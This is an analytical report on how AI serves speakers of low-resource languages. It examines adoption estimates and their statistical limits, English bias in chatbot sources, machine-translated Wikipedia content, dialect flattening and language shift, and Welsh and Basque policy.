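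Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, warns that weak moderation lets incitement through in minority languages and also removes legitimate political speech. According to research Olofsson cites, widely used hate-speech detectors are much less accurate on Nigerian political posts that mix languages or use Pidgin than their reported accuracy suggests.

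Olofsson's other main example is weaker. Before Kenya's 2022 elections, investigators found that Facebook had approved advertisements containing hate speech in English as well as Swahili, so the example doesn't show that language caused the moderation failure.

Olofsson wants governments to make developers report accuracy and safety in every language they say they support, and to withhold approval for sensitive uses where a system falls short. The EU's AI Act generally requires no such reporting, and the New Delhi commitments on testing are voluntary. With a reporting rule, speakers would know which systems they can trust. But companies could respond by dropping small languages from their official lists to avoid the cost of testing.

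## Do speakers of low-resource languages use AI less, and what does it cost them?

Misra and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that 9.9% of working-age people in countries where a low-resource language dominates used an AI tool in 2025, compared with 21.3% in other countries. But the low-resource-language countries also tend to be poorer and have fewer people online. After allowing for income, electricity, internet access and age, the team put the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of those countries' current level of use. In a country with 10 million working-age people, that would mean 210,000 fewer AI users.

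### How Microsoft counts AI users

The estimate relies on AI User Share, Microsoft's measure of the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Anyone who visits one of 19 tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, even once counts as a user, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft sees these visits mainly on Windows computers whose owners share usage data, so it estimates everyone else's use.

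In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how they estimate the share of a country's working-age people who use AI, which they call AI User Share. Suppose 20% of working-age people have a computer and 30% of the country's Windows users visit an AI tool. Multiplying these gives 6% who use AI on a computer. If phones account for 1.5 times as much of the country's web traffic as computers, they assume that 9% use AI on a phone. They then add the two figures and subtract the estimated overlap (9% of 6%, or about 0.5%), which gives an AI User Share of 14.5%.

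This could hide some of the effect of language. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of people in Bangladesh personally use a computer. Those who do are probably richer and better educated than other Bangladeshis, and more likely to know English. If language deters phone users from AI more than it deters computer users, Microsoft's method will miss the difference. AI User Share also doesn't record which language people use, so it is evidence only about whether speakers are served.

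### Comparing similar countries

Misra and colleagues sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by how much text each has in FineWeb2, then classified each country by its dominant language. They used GPT-5 to identify that language from the CIA World Factbook. Countries whose dominant language was high- or mid-resource formed the comparison group.

Comparing Malawi with Norway would reveal little about language, because Norway is far richer and nearly everyone there is online. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones:

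1. They used income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population to estimate the probability, *p*, that a country would have a low-resource language.
2. They counted each low-resource country once and gave each comparison country a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A poor, badly connected comparison country with a *p* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. A rich one with a *p* of 0.05 gets about 0.05, so it hardly affects the result.
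3. They fitted a curve to the weighted data, again allowing for the same four factors, and used it to estimate how many people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language weren't holding them back.

The answer was 12.1%, compared with the 10.0% who actually did. The team also tried three other methods:

| Method | Gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted curve (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
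| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate prediction of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression without weights | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

All four estimates of the gap are around two points, but two of the intervals barely include zero. The estimates also come from the same data, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in it.

Weighting makes the comparison fairer, but the result effectively relies on fewer countries. Two countries with weights of 4 and 1 together provide about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted countries. By the same calculation, the whole comparison group is equivalent to about 21 equally weighted countries.

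The researchers controlled for income but not for schooling or literacy. If low-resource countries have worse schools than equally poor countries elsewhere, some of the two-point gap is due to education. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language is well resourced.

They found no statistically significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025, and concluded that low-resource countries "are not catching up." The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The estimated change was 0.08 points, with a confidence interval from −1.21 to 2.00, which is consistent with the gap halving or nearly doubling.

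### One language per country

Giving each country a single language produces some odd labels. Angola counts as high-resource because of Portuguese and Benin because of French, although millions of people there mainly speak African languages. Ivory Coast, where French is also the official language, counts as low-resource. Kenya and Tanzania share Swahili but are in different groups, because Kenya's label comes from English. Paraguay counts as high-resource because of Spanish, although most Paraguayans speak Guarani, which the researchers give as an example of a low-resource language. They describe Indonesian as mid-resource but label Indonesia low-resource.

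Putting many speakers of low-resource languages in the comparison group probably makes the estimated gap too small. Misra and colleagues tried other ways of classifying countries and found similar or larger gaps, which is somewhat reassuring.

National figures don't show AI use among minority-language speakers separately. New Zealand has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, at 43% in early 2026, but this doesn't show how many Māori speakers use AI. Norway's national rate doesn't show how many Sámi speakers do, either.

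Of the 147 economies, 36 have no figure of their own. Microsoft had too little data for them, so it gave each one the average for a group of neighbours. Benin, Niger and Nigeria therefore all had an AI User Share of 8.7% in the first half of 2025, which hides any real difference between Niger, labelled low-resource, and the other two, labelled high-resource. The calculation also counts the 12 West African countries that share this figure as 12 separate pieces of evidence, so the published intervals are too narrow.

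Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi and Laos as countries where a low-resource language holds back AI adoption. Laos has its own adoption figure, but Malawi's is an average across Malawi, Madagascar, Mozambique and Angola, so it doesn't measure adoption in Malawi alone.

Speaking a low-resource language probably reduces AI use somewhat, since people have less reason to use a tool that answers them badly. But the estimate of a fifth is rough, and the true effect could be close to zero or well above two points.

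### Language or internet access?

Internet access explains much more of the gap between rich and poor countries than language could. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures for each step on the way to using AI in the Global North, which is mostly rich countries, and the Global South:

| | North (%) | South (%) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 | 1.10 |
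| Uses the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 | 1.37 |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 | 1.45 |
| Uses AI | 27.5 | 15.4 | 1.79 |

Among people with digital skills, about 39% use AI in the North and 32% in the South, so the North's lead shrinks from 79% to about 23%. Language can explain only part of the remaining difference, because income, schooling and other factors also affect whether a skilled internet user tries AI. The figures for the different steps come from different sources and years, so the division is approximate.

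In Bangladesh, internet access varies widely even though most people speak the same language. Roy and Roy report that 36.5% of people in rural areas use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns and cities. If the same proportion of internet users tried AI in both places, people in urban areas would be about twice as likely to use it, even if chatbots had perfect Bengali. A tax on mobile data, which rose from 3% in the 2016 financial year to 23% in 2024, makes it harder for poor families to get online. Official figures may also overstate access, because a household with one shared phone counts as connected even if a student in it rarely gets to use the phone.

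Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* examined the 15 economies with the lowest internet use among those with their own figures. On average, 23% of internet users there used AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. The figure was 34% in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan, though the language study labels both countries low-resource. The Microsoft team concluded that the main barrier is poor access rather than lack of demand.

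That seems right, but language may matter more as more Zambians get connected, because the minority who are online now probably know English better than the rest. The percentages are also uncertain because each is one estimate divided by another. The same method puts AI use among Burundi's internet users at 55%, because it divides an average for all of East Africa by Burundi's very low rate of internet use.

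### Newer figures

Microsoft's figures since the language study compare regions, not language groups:

| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

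The figures for the second quarter come from Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Microsoft says the divide is widening. The percentage-point gap between the Global North and the Global South has grown by more than 25%, but the ratio between their usage rates has barely changed, because use has grown at nearly the same rate in both regions. The Global South includes most Spanish and Arabic speakers, so neither measure isolates the effect of language.

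Figures are available for 20 of the countries that Misra and colleagues labelled low-resource. Average AI use in these countries rose from 9.6% in the first half of 2025 to 11.5% in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 19%, compared with 18% worldwide. Five of them (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia) were among the 15 economies where use grew fastest, but they started from low levels. Laos's 31% increase, for example, took it only from 6.0% to 7.8%. Low-resource countries therefore don't seem to be falling further behind in relative terms, but they aren't closing the gap quickly.

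### What happened when AI got better at Korean

A more direct test is whether people use AI more after a model improves in their language. South Korea is Microsoft's main example. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, the largest increase of any country. The share then rose to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 40.6% in the second.

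OpenAI's models have become much better at Korean. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft considers GPT-4o the turning point, because Koreans could rely on it for everyday tasks such as drafting and translation.

However, the country changed in other ways at the same time. In April 2025, the month Microsoft says GPT-4o reached all users, Koreans began sharing ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. The craze brought in millions of first-time users, and making an image takes very little language. In September, a month after GPT-5 came out, the government set up a national AI strategy committee, and schools and public services were also adopting AI. Microsoft lists government policy, the models' improved Korean and the image craze as causes, but doesn't estimate how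 much each contributed.

AI use can also grow quickly without any change in language. In the same half-year, it rose by about 4.5 points in the United Arab Emirates, nearly as much as in South Korea, though from a much higher level. Microsoft credits the Emirates' early AI strategy and high public trust in the technology.

Japan is Microsoft's other example. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). The share of people using AI in Japan rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026, but Microsoft also points to new national policies and a wider choice of AI products there.

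Microsoft suggests that better support for local languages is driving growth in AI use across Asia, and cites higher scores on MMMLU, a version of the MMLU test in 14 languages. But growth didn't closely follow the languages on the test. Use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand, Japan, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey, and the test covers only two of their main languages, Korean and Japanese. Use also grew by about a quarter in Russia, Belarus and El Salvador, whose main languages AI already handled well. In Kenya it grew by only 12%, although Swahili is one of the 14 languages. Models may have improved in Thai and Mongolian too, but MMMLU doesn't measure this.

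Microsoft acknowledges that Korean is not a low-resource language, but calls the Korean case encouraging for countries whose languages are. Differences in internet access limit the comparison. About 98% of South Koreans are online, so nearly all of them could try a better chatbot as soon as it came out. In Malawi, only about 20% of people are online, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion*, so far fewer could try a model that suddenly became fluent in Chichewa.

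Price can affect AI use as much as a chatbot's fluency in the user's language. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the chatbot being free and to promotion by companies such as Huawei, not to better performance in African languages.

### Advice on health, farming and schoolwork

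The number of people who use AI doesn't show what they gained from it. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages*, a blog post from the think tank Center for Global Development, mentions AI systems that mistranslated medical and farming advice and one that falsely reported the death of an Indian chief minister. It doesn't say how many such errors occurred or whether they harmed anyone. The examples are still a useful warning, because a farmer who is told the wrong dose of pesticide in fluent-sounding Chichewa may be worse off than one who gets no answer.

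Even with perfect translation, some failures would remain, such as a chatbot recommending a drug that the local clinic doesn't stock. People also mix languages. A Rwandan mother might speak Kinyarwanda but use French words for anything medical, and a system built for only one language may misunderstand her. Dialects can also cause failures, such as when farmers in the inland Democratic Republic of the Congo use a service built for Kenyan Swahili.

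Organizations that want a reliable service often have to adapt a model themselves. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan charity, did this with more than a million real questions and answers about maternal and newborn health. The Center for Global Development calls this kind of work costly and arduous. It doesn't report whether Jacaranda's service improved the health of mothers or babies.

The expert scores in the Rwandan study measure the quality of answers, not patients' health. A good answer helps patients only if a health worker reads it, trusts it and can act on it. Where no doctor is available, even a mediocre answer might be an improvement, so the right comparison is with what people would otherwise do, not with a chatbot in English.

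Poor support for a language may harm people most in their schoolwork. Nam reports that AI users in the Global South focus more on learning and skills than users in the North, who more often use AI for shopping and looking things up.

Roy and Roy cite two experiments on the language of teaching, neither of which involved AI. In 2017, Roussel and colleagues gave 294 university students the same academic material in their own language or in a foreign one. Those who studied in a foreign language without extra support learned less of the content, and didn't make up for it by learning more of the language. In 2018, Soosai Raj and colleagues found that students in India who weren't strong in English learned a programming concept better when taught in both Tamil and English than in English alone.

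These results suggest that a student who has to study with a chatbot in English learns less than one who can use their own language. They don't show how much an AI tutor helps in either language. The strongest models now solve school maths problems almost equally well in Bengali and English, so Roy and Roy's assumption that general-purpose models will explain things in English is out of date for Bengali, the language they write about. For a rural Bangladeshi student, the cost of data may be a bigger obstacle than language.

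#### Separating language from literacy

Many services change several things at once. Suppose a charity replaces English text messages to farmers with an AI service that speaks Chichewa, and more farmers follow its advice. The reason might be the language, or it might be that farmers who can't read can now listen. To find out, the charity would have to assign farmers at random to each combination of language and format. These invented results show the share of farmers who follow the advice:

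| | Text (%) | Voice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 20 |
| Chichewa | 15 | 40 |

Switching from English to Chichewa adds only 5 points for text messages, which many farmers can't read, but 20 points for voice messages. If the charity had compared only English text with Chichewa voice, it would have found a gain of 30 points and might have credited all of it to the language.

Speech recognizers learn from recordings, and young men in cities are easier to record than elderly women in villages, as the Center for Global Development points out. A recognizer that does well on average may therefore fail for an old woman on a crackling phone line. Trials of voice services should report results for different groups of speakers, because a single overall success rate would hide such failures. They should also compare the service with no AI, and measure harvests or test scores as well as the number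 of messages people send.

### Translation and trade

The best-known evidence that translation software changes people's incomes predates LLMs. In 2014, eBay introduced a better system for translating between English and Spanish. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that the system increased exports on the site by 10.9%. Sellers in the United States could now reach buyers in Latin America who hadn't understood their listings.

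The study is unusually good evidence of cause and effect because the translation system changed at a known time and only for some markets. But Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of training text. A Quechua speaker in Peru who also reads Spanish could already use the Spanish version, so adding Quechua would create new trade mainly among people who read Quechua but not Spanish. Translation could be worth more to a weaver who speaks only Quechua and wants to sell abroad, if the software translates well enough for buyers to trust the listing.

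Improvements for speakers of a dominant language can also leave others relatively worse off. If translation software lets Spanish-speaking weavers sell abroad but doesn't support Quechua, Quechua-speaking weavers face more competition without gaining customers. The eBay study doesn't show whether this happened.

### Whose sources a chatbot uses

Someone who gets a fluent answer in their own language may still get another country's account of events. Many chatbots now search for documents and base their answers on what they find. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested whether language affects which documents a model relies on.

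RealKM's *Are chatbots widening the digital language gap?* (2026) describes how researchers wrote news stories about wars and local events, with conflicting details in different languages. Because the details differed, the researchers could tell from an answer which document the model had used.

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, found that models favoured documents in the language of the question, both when searching and when writing the answer. If there were none, the models tended to rely on documents in high-resource languages. This happened with questions of opinion as well as fact.

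Suppose a Wolof radio station and a French newspaper report different death tolls for a flood in Senegal. Someone who asks a chatbot about the flood in French will probably get the newspaper's figure, and someone who asks in Wolof will probably get the radio station's, if it has published a transcript. If the only local report is in Pulaar, another Senegalese language, a person who asks in Wolof will probably get the French account, even though the Pulaar reporter may have been the only one at the scene. Either answer could be right, but the person asking has no reason to suspect that another version exists.

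Speakers of a low-resource language face this problem more often because a document in their language is less likely to exist. Their reporting also reaches fewer people, since models tend to pass over it when someone asks in another language. Sharma and colleagues warn that AI could reinforce "information cocoons", in which each language group sees mostly its own sources, and further marginalize the views of smaller groups.

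The experiment used older models and invented documents. Search Engine Land, a trade publication about web search, has since compared the pages that AI products cite with the pages that people see in ordinary search results. It divided English's share of the citations by its share of the search results, so a score above 1 means that the product favours English:

| Product | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 2.6 |
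| Microsoft Copilot | 1.07 |
| Google's AI search | 0.79 |

If English pages made up 20% of a website's appearances in ordinary search results, they would make up about 52% of ChatGPT's citations of that site, but only about 21% of Copilot's. Search Engine Land suggests that Copilot and Google do better because they use search indexes that have handled many languages for years. If so, developers could reduce the bias toward English by improving the search step, without training a new model.

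These figures don't cover low-resource languages separately, and a score of 1 means only that a product is no more biased towards English than ordinary search. If ordinary search seldom finds pages in Wolof, an AI product that scores 1 will seldom cite them either.

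## Does AI strengthen or weaken the languages themselves?

Catalan has better digital support than many languages in a similar position, yet its everyday use is declining. In a 2023 survey, only 32.6% of people in Catalonia used it more than any other language. *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l'accent* (Abellà, 2026) calls this a paradox, but good tools only make it possible to use a language. People mostly choose between languages for reasons that have little to do with software, so AI's effect on a language depends on whether it changes those reasons.

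### Why communities give up a language

Languages die more often because parents stop speaking them to their children than because adults forget them. Chang draws on the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman, who stressed both this handover between generations and the settings where people use a language, such as home, school and public offices. A language can lose these settings one at a time while its speakers still value it. If children need the dominant language for school and work, parents may start speaking it at home to give them a head start. Low prestige has a similar effect, because children don't want to speak a language that others mock.

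*Language endangerment*, a review that borrows methods from conservation biology, reports only two factors independently associated with endangerment worldwide: road density and average years of schooling. National income has no clear effect after researchers account for the tendency of neighbouring and related languages to be similarly endangered.

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* finds that languages that border or overlap with many others are less endangered. This is evidence against the idea that roads harm languages by bringing speakers of different languages together. A chatbot is a new kind of contact with English or Mandarin, but contact alone doesn't seem to make people abandon their language. The danger is probably greater when people can get something they need only in the dominant language.

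Years of schooling is a crude measure because it doesn't show which language teachers use. Curaçao teaches primary pupils in its Creole language, Papiamentu. Aruba teaches them in Dutch, although most people there speak the same Creole, which they spell differently and call Papiamento. According to Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, Papiamentu is the main language in 78.8% of homes in Curaçao. In Aruba, about 78% mainly speak Papiamento at home, either alone or alongside another language. So primary schooling in Dutch hasn't pushed Papiamento out of Aruban homes.

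Indonesia has 425 endangered languages, the most of any country. Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026) calls this a direct result of making Indonesian the sole language of education and government. But Indonesia has more than 700 languages, so at most about 60% are endangered, compared with almost half worldwide. The policy may therefore explain less than the article suggests.

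AI could affect several of these pressures. An AI tutor that works well only in English makes English more necessary for schoolwork. A chatbot that speaks good Hakka might raise the language's standing among teenagers in Taiwan. AI has less influence over the language parents speak to a two-year-old, which probably matters most.

Many languages would decline even without AI. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites a projection by Bromham and colleagues that language loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month. A rise in losses alone would not show that AI caused any of them.

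### Which language do bilinguals use with a chatbot?

AI may harm small languages if speakers switch to the dominant language to get better answers. A Hakka speaker who asks AI about homework, work and health in Mandarin uses Hakka less and gets out of practice at discussing those subjects in it. Children in the family then hear Hakka for fewer purposes, and some never learn it well enough to teach their own children. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga predicts that people will naturally shift towards the languages that AI supports better.

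The evidence for even the first step is thin. Bush and colleagues provide some of the little there is. They asked 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and culture. Students could write in any language, and the chatbot had instructions to reply in the language of their latest message. The students also reported which language they mainly used in different settings:

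| Setting | Most common choice | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Papiamentu/o | 83.3 |
| Family | Papiamentu/o | 73.8 |
| University | Dutch | 59.5 |
| AI | English | 66.7 |

AI was the only setting in which English came first. English also dominated both of the observed conversations, though the topic made some difference. These are the average shares of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish:

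| Students | University chat (%) | Food and culture chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 14.9 | 23.6 |
| 18 using GPT-5.5 | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| 24 using Llama 4 | 23.9 | 24.5 |

Only the rise among GPT-5.5 users was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers didn't assign students to the models at random, so the difference between the two groups may have nothing to do with the models.

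The students may have used so much English for at least two reasons. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, and people tend to reply in the language they are addressed in. About nine in ten of the students also used AI at least weekly already, and may have learned not to expect much of its Papiamentu. Bush and colleagues didn't vary the opening language or the quality of the answers, so they couldn't tell how much either mattered.

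A few exchanges went wrong because of language. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, got a reply in Spanish, and switched to English to tell the chatbot to speak Papiamentu. Another wrote two words of Dutch, got a reply mostly in Papiamentu, and also switched to English, to say that the question made no sense.

Papiamentu may not have lost anything in these conversations, because students who discussed their degree with a chatbot in English might otherwise have discussed it with a lecturer in Dutch. The loss would be clearer if chatbots had replaced conversations in Papiamentu, such as asking a grandmother for recipes. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same families for years and record what AI replaced.

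People also choose a language to suit the task. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant*, a 2025 laboratory study, gave non-native English speakers an AI aid to use during live conversations. The study counted 76 typed requests of four kinds, of which 33 were in English only, 15 in the speaker's own language only, and 28 in a mixture. All 16 keyword requests were in English, but people explaining the reasons for a decision usually mixed languages. Participants often chose whatever was simplest or fitted the conversation they were already having.

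People who switch to English may not get answers as good as native speakers get, either. *Lost in Translation* (2026) studies how a user's fluency in English affects a model's responses. It cites work by Dedema and colleagues as evidence that bilinguals may tend to use English with LLMs even when it isn't their first language.

There is a longer record of which languages bilinguals choose on social media than with AI. In a survey of young people in the Basque Country, Gazteen Euskal Behatokia's *Euskararen Eguna* found that 36.2% used Basque on social media but only 9.6% used it more than any other language. The share who used Basque more than any other language was 18.7% in the province of Gipuzkoa and 3.6% in Araba. Young people in both provinces can use the same apps, so the difference must come mostly from their surroundings, such as how many of their friends know Basque.

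Conversations with a chatbot are private, so people could have less reason to avoid a minority language there than on social media, where someone who posts in Basque loses the readers who know only Spanish. A shy learner might also find it easier to practise with a chatbot than in public, if the chatbot's Basque is good. Nobody has shown that this happens on any scale.

### Machine translation in the training data

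AI could also damage a language's written record, in four steps:

1. Someone uses a machine translator to publish pages in a small language that they can't read.
2. A web crawler collects the pages. A classifier labels them with the right language but doesn't check whether the sentences make sense.
3. Developers train a new model on the pages, and it learns the mistakes as if they were normal usage.
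4. People use the new model to publish more pages.

Small languages are more exposed to machine-translated text because they have so little other text online. If a language has a million words online, all written by people, and one enthusiast posts 3,000 machine-translated articles of 500 words each, machine output becomes 60% of the language's online text. The same number of articles in English would not noticeably change the proportion.

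The best-known evidence on this question predates the spread of chatbot text on the web. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) examined 6.38 billion web sentences that had a counterpart in at least one other language. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data existed in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Few people pay human translators to put the same web page into eight languages, so machines probably produced much of this text.

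Sentences that appeared in more languages were also simpler. English sentences that appeared in two languages averaged 104 characters, compared with 60 for those in eight or more. This suggests that small languages receive a lot of short, low-quality content, such as lists and advertising copy, and little of the more complex writing that a model could learn from.

The 57.1% figure is a share of sentences that have translations, not of the whole web. A sentence that appears in many languages was not necessarily translated by a machine, since people have translated the Bible into more languages than any other book.

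#### Wikipedias that nobody can read

Wikipedia is often one of the few sources of training text for small languages. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that much of the Wikipedia text in some of these languages is unchecked machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of articles were unchecked machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of Inuktitut pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

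The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of it. Hardly any of the roughly 57,000 Greenlandic speakers had written for it. Many articles seemed to come straight from a machine translator, including one that gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and later asked for its closure. Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025, partly because AI tools had often produced nonsense in Greenlandic.

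Closing the edition stops new errors from appearing there, but existing ones remain in copies that developers have already downloaded. It also leaves Greenlanders with no Wikipedia in their language. By contrast, the Wikipedia in Inari Sámi, which a few hundred people speak in northern Finland, has several thousand articles because fluent speakers check them and schools use the site in lessons.

Machine translation has since improved, so a page translated today should contain fewer mistakes. Machine-translated text can even improve a model if the translation system is decent and there is enough human writing to go with it. This worked for Chichewa in Microsoft's BYOL project, but Greenlandic lacked both a decent translation system and enough human writing.

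It is well established that poor translations have entered the written record of small languages. They probably made later models worse in languages like Greenlandic, but measuring the effect would mean training one model with the poor translations and another without them. There is no evidence so far that bad Wikipedia articles make people speak a language less.

### Dialects and the standard form

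A model that helps people use a language may still favour one variety of it. Curaçao's Papiamentu and Aruba's Papiamento sound much alike, but Papiamentu is spelled as it sounds, while Papiamento is spelled according to the origins of its words. Meta added Papiamento to its translation system in 2022, and Google added Papiamentu to its own in 2024. The two varieties share an international language code, so a classifier that relies on the code does not distinguish them. Bush and colleagues tried to separate them in the students' messages but gave up because many messages were too short. A model trained on the mixture may answer an Aruban in Curaçao's spelling, or use both spellings in one sentence.

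Rarer forms can also disappear because a language model tends to produce the forms that are common in its training data. Suppose 70% of speakers use one word for "potato" and 30% use another. A model that always picked the likelier word would never write the rarer one. If the model wrote half of all new text, the rarer word's share would fall from 30% to 15%. It would stay at 15% if people kept writing as before, but would halve again to 7.5% if they began to copy the mixture they read.

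Real models vary their choices, so the effect would be weaker than this. *Losing our Tail, Again* predicts that it will be worse in minority languages and in languages whose words take many forms. Chang cites evidence from larger languages, a 2026 study by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts. Rewriting by LLMs kept the main content but made the writing less varied and removed some clues to the writer's identity. Chang warns that this doesn't establish the same effect for Hakka. The features most at risk in Hakka would include dialect words, kinship terms and ways of being polite, and a test of factual accuracy would miss their loss.

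Standard forms have advantages too. Schools need agreed spellings, and a speech recognizer works better when everyone writes a word the same way. Textbooks and broadcasters favoured some dialects long before AI did. AI may add to the pressure on other dialects because it can also rewrite private letters and messages, which editors never touched.

Basque speakers have mixed feelings about machine translation. *When minoritized languages encounter MT* reports on a survey of language specialists and general users and a focus group of translators and interpreters. Participants were generally positive about machine translation but worried about its effect on how Basque develops. Zientzia.eus' *Basque chat, Basque chat* discusses the fear that chatbots will produce a "flat" Basque, and points out that people complained of flat Basque before chatbots existed. Speakers who seldom hear lively, colloquial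 Basque have little chance to learn it, whatever software they use.

The Basque research centre Soziolinguistika Klusterra (2025) studied machine translation in 25 settings across workplaces, health care, the media and schools. It looked for adaptations and innovations as well as distortions, which is sensible because not every change harms a language.

### Archives, keyboards and lessons

Many endangered languages have more recorded speech than written text, and transcribing speech by hand is slow. Suppose a linguist needs 20 hours to transcribe an hour of speech, but only five to correct a good machine transcript of it. An archive of 500 hours would then take 2,500 hours of work instead of 10,000.

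The time saved depends on accuracy. If a speech recognizer gets a third of words wrong, as Meta's does in many African languages, correcting the transcript may take as long as starting again. Even so, a poor transcript can make an archive searchable. If a speaker mentions a village three times in a recording and the recognizer gets each mention right 66% of the time, a search has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, provided the errors are independent. A family could find a grandparent's story this way.

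Kornaraki (2026), in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, reports on a new Microsoft speech initiative that includes Romani and Tsakonian, a small language of southern Greece. Community organizations can also build speech tools themselves, as Te Hiku Media did with its transcription tools for Māori.

Keyboards and spellcheckers are more modest tools, but people need them every time they write. Ranathunga points out that many languages still have no spellchecker, although developers treat spelling correction as a solved problem because it works in English. Even a missing letter on a keyboard may be enough to make someone write a text message in the dominant language, but the Basque figures suggest that fixing this wouldn't bring most young people back to the language.

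It is easier to see how AI tutors could influence language use, because a learner can practise with one at any hour and make mistakes without embarrassment. Studies should measure whether learners later use the language more with other people, rather than how many hours they spend with an app, since a learner could complete every lesson and still speak English at home.

AI translation could reduce the demand for language lessons. The novelist and interpreter Diego Marani, quoted in Islands Business, expects it to make learning languages unnecessary. Someone who moves to Wales could read every Welsh notice on a phone and never learn Welsh. But translation also weakens the pressure that drives language shift. If a Hakka speaker could deal with any office or employer through a reliable translator, parents would have less reason to give up Hakka for their children's sake. No study has measured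 which effect is larger.

### Welsh

Laws in Wales require many organizations to provide services in Welsh, and a regulator, the Welsh Language Commissioner, enforces them. In a policy statement on AI, the Welsh Language Commissioner (2025) ties this work to the national aim of increasing both the number of Welsh speakers and the use of the language. The Commissioner also warns against complying strictly with the rules while achieving little for Welsh speakers.

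The rules address part of the harm that Ranathunga fears. ProMo Cymru's *AI and the Welsh language* reports that the Commissioner thinks a chatbot that starts in Welsh and then reverts to English probably breaks the standards, as does some automated translation of official documents. A Welsh speaker who runs into either can complain, which a Papiamentu speaker using a commercial chatbot cannot. But the standards apply only to certain organizations, not to every AI product that people in Wales use.

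Public money has also paid for tools that companies would be unlikely to build. Welsh Government's *AI and the Welsh language* (2024) describes Lleisiwr, a service developed by Bangor University that lets people who may lose their voice to motor neurone disease or throat cancer go on communicating in Welsh. Few people need it, but it is one of the clearest benefits of language technology, because its users would otherwise have to talk to their families through a machine that speaks English.

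Good tools haven't made Welsh the language young people usually use on their phones. In a survey of about 1,600 young people, covered in the BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media*, a large majority communicated mainly in English on social media, even with other Welsh speakers. But according to the underlying report, the Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people*, more than a third of the sample had been to mainly English-medium schools and spoke very little Welsh. Use of Welsh was much higher among those who had learned it at home or gone to a Welsh-medium school.

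Home and school seem to matter more than software, which fits what linguists know about language shift. However, children who learn Welsh at home may also differ in other ways. Respondents to the Welsh Government's *Call for information on Welsh language* (2024) wanted conversational AI that could understand Welsh and reply in it. The survey of young people suggests that such a chatbot would mostly help those who already want to speak Welsh.

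### Anishinaabemowin

Anishinaabemowin, which includes the Ojibwe, Odawa and Potawatomi languages, has fewer than 10,000 speakers in the United States and around 25,000 in Canada. NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026) describes the work of Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe in Michigan whose grandmother is one of the last fluent speakers of their dialect. Boyer got the idea for a talking robot from a toy that spoke English to children, and children now program the robots to speak Indigenous languages.

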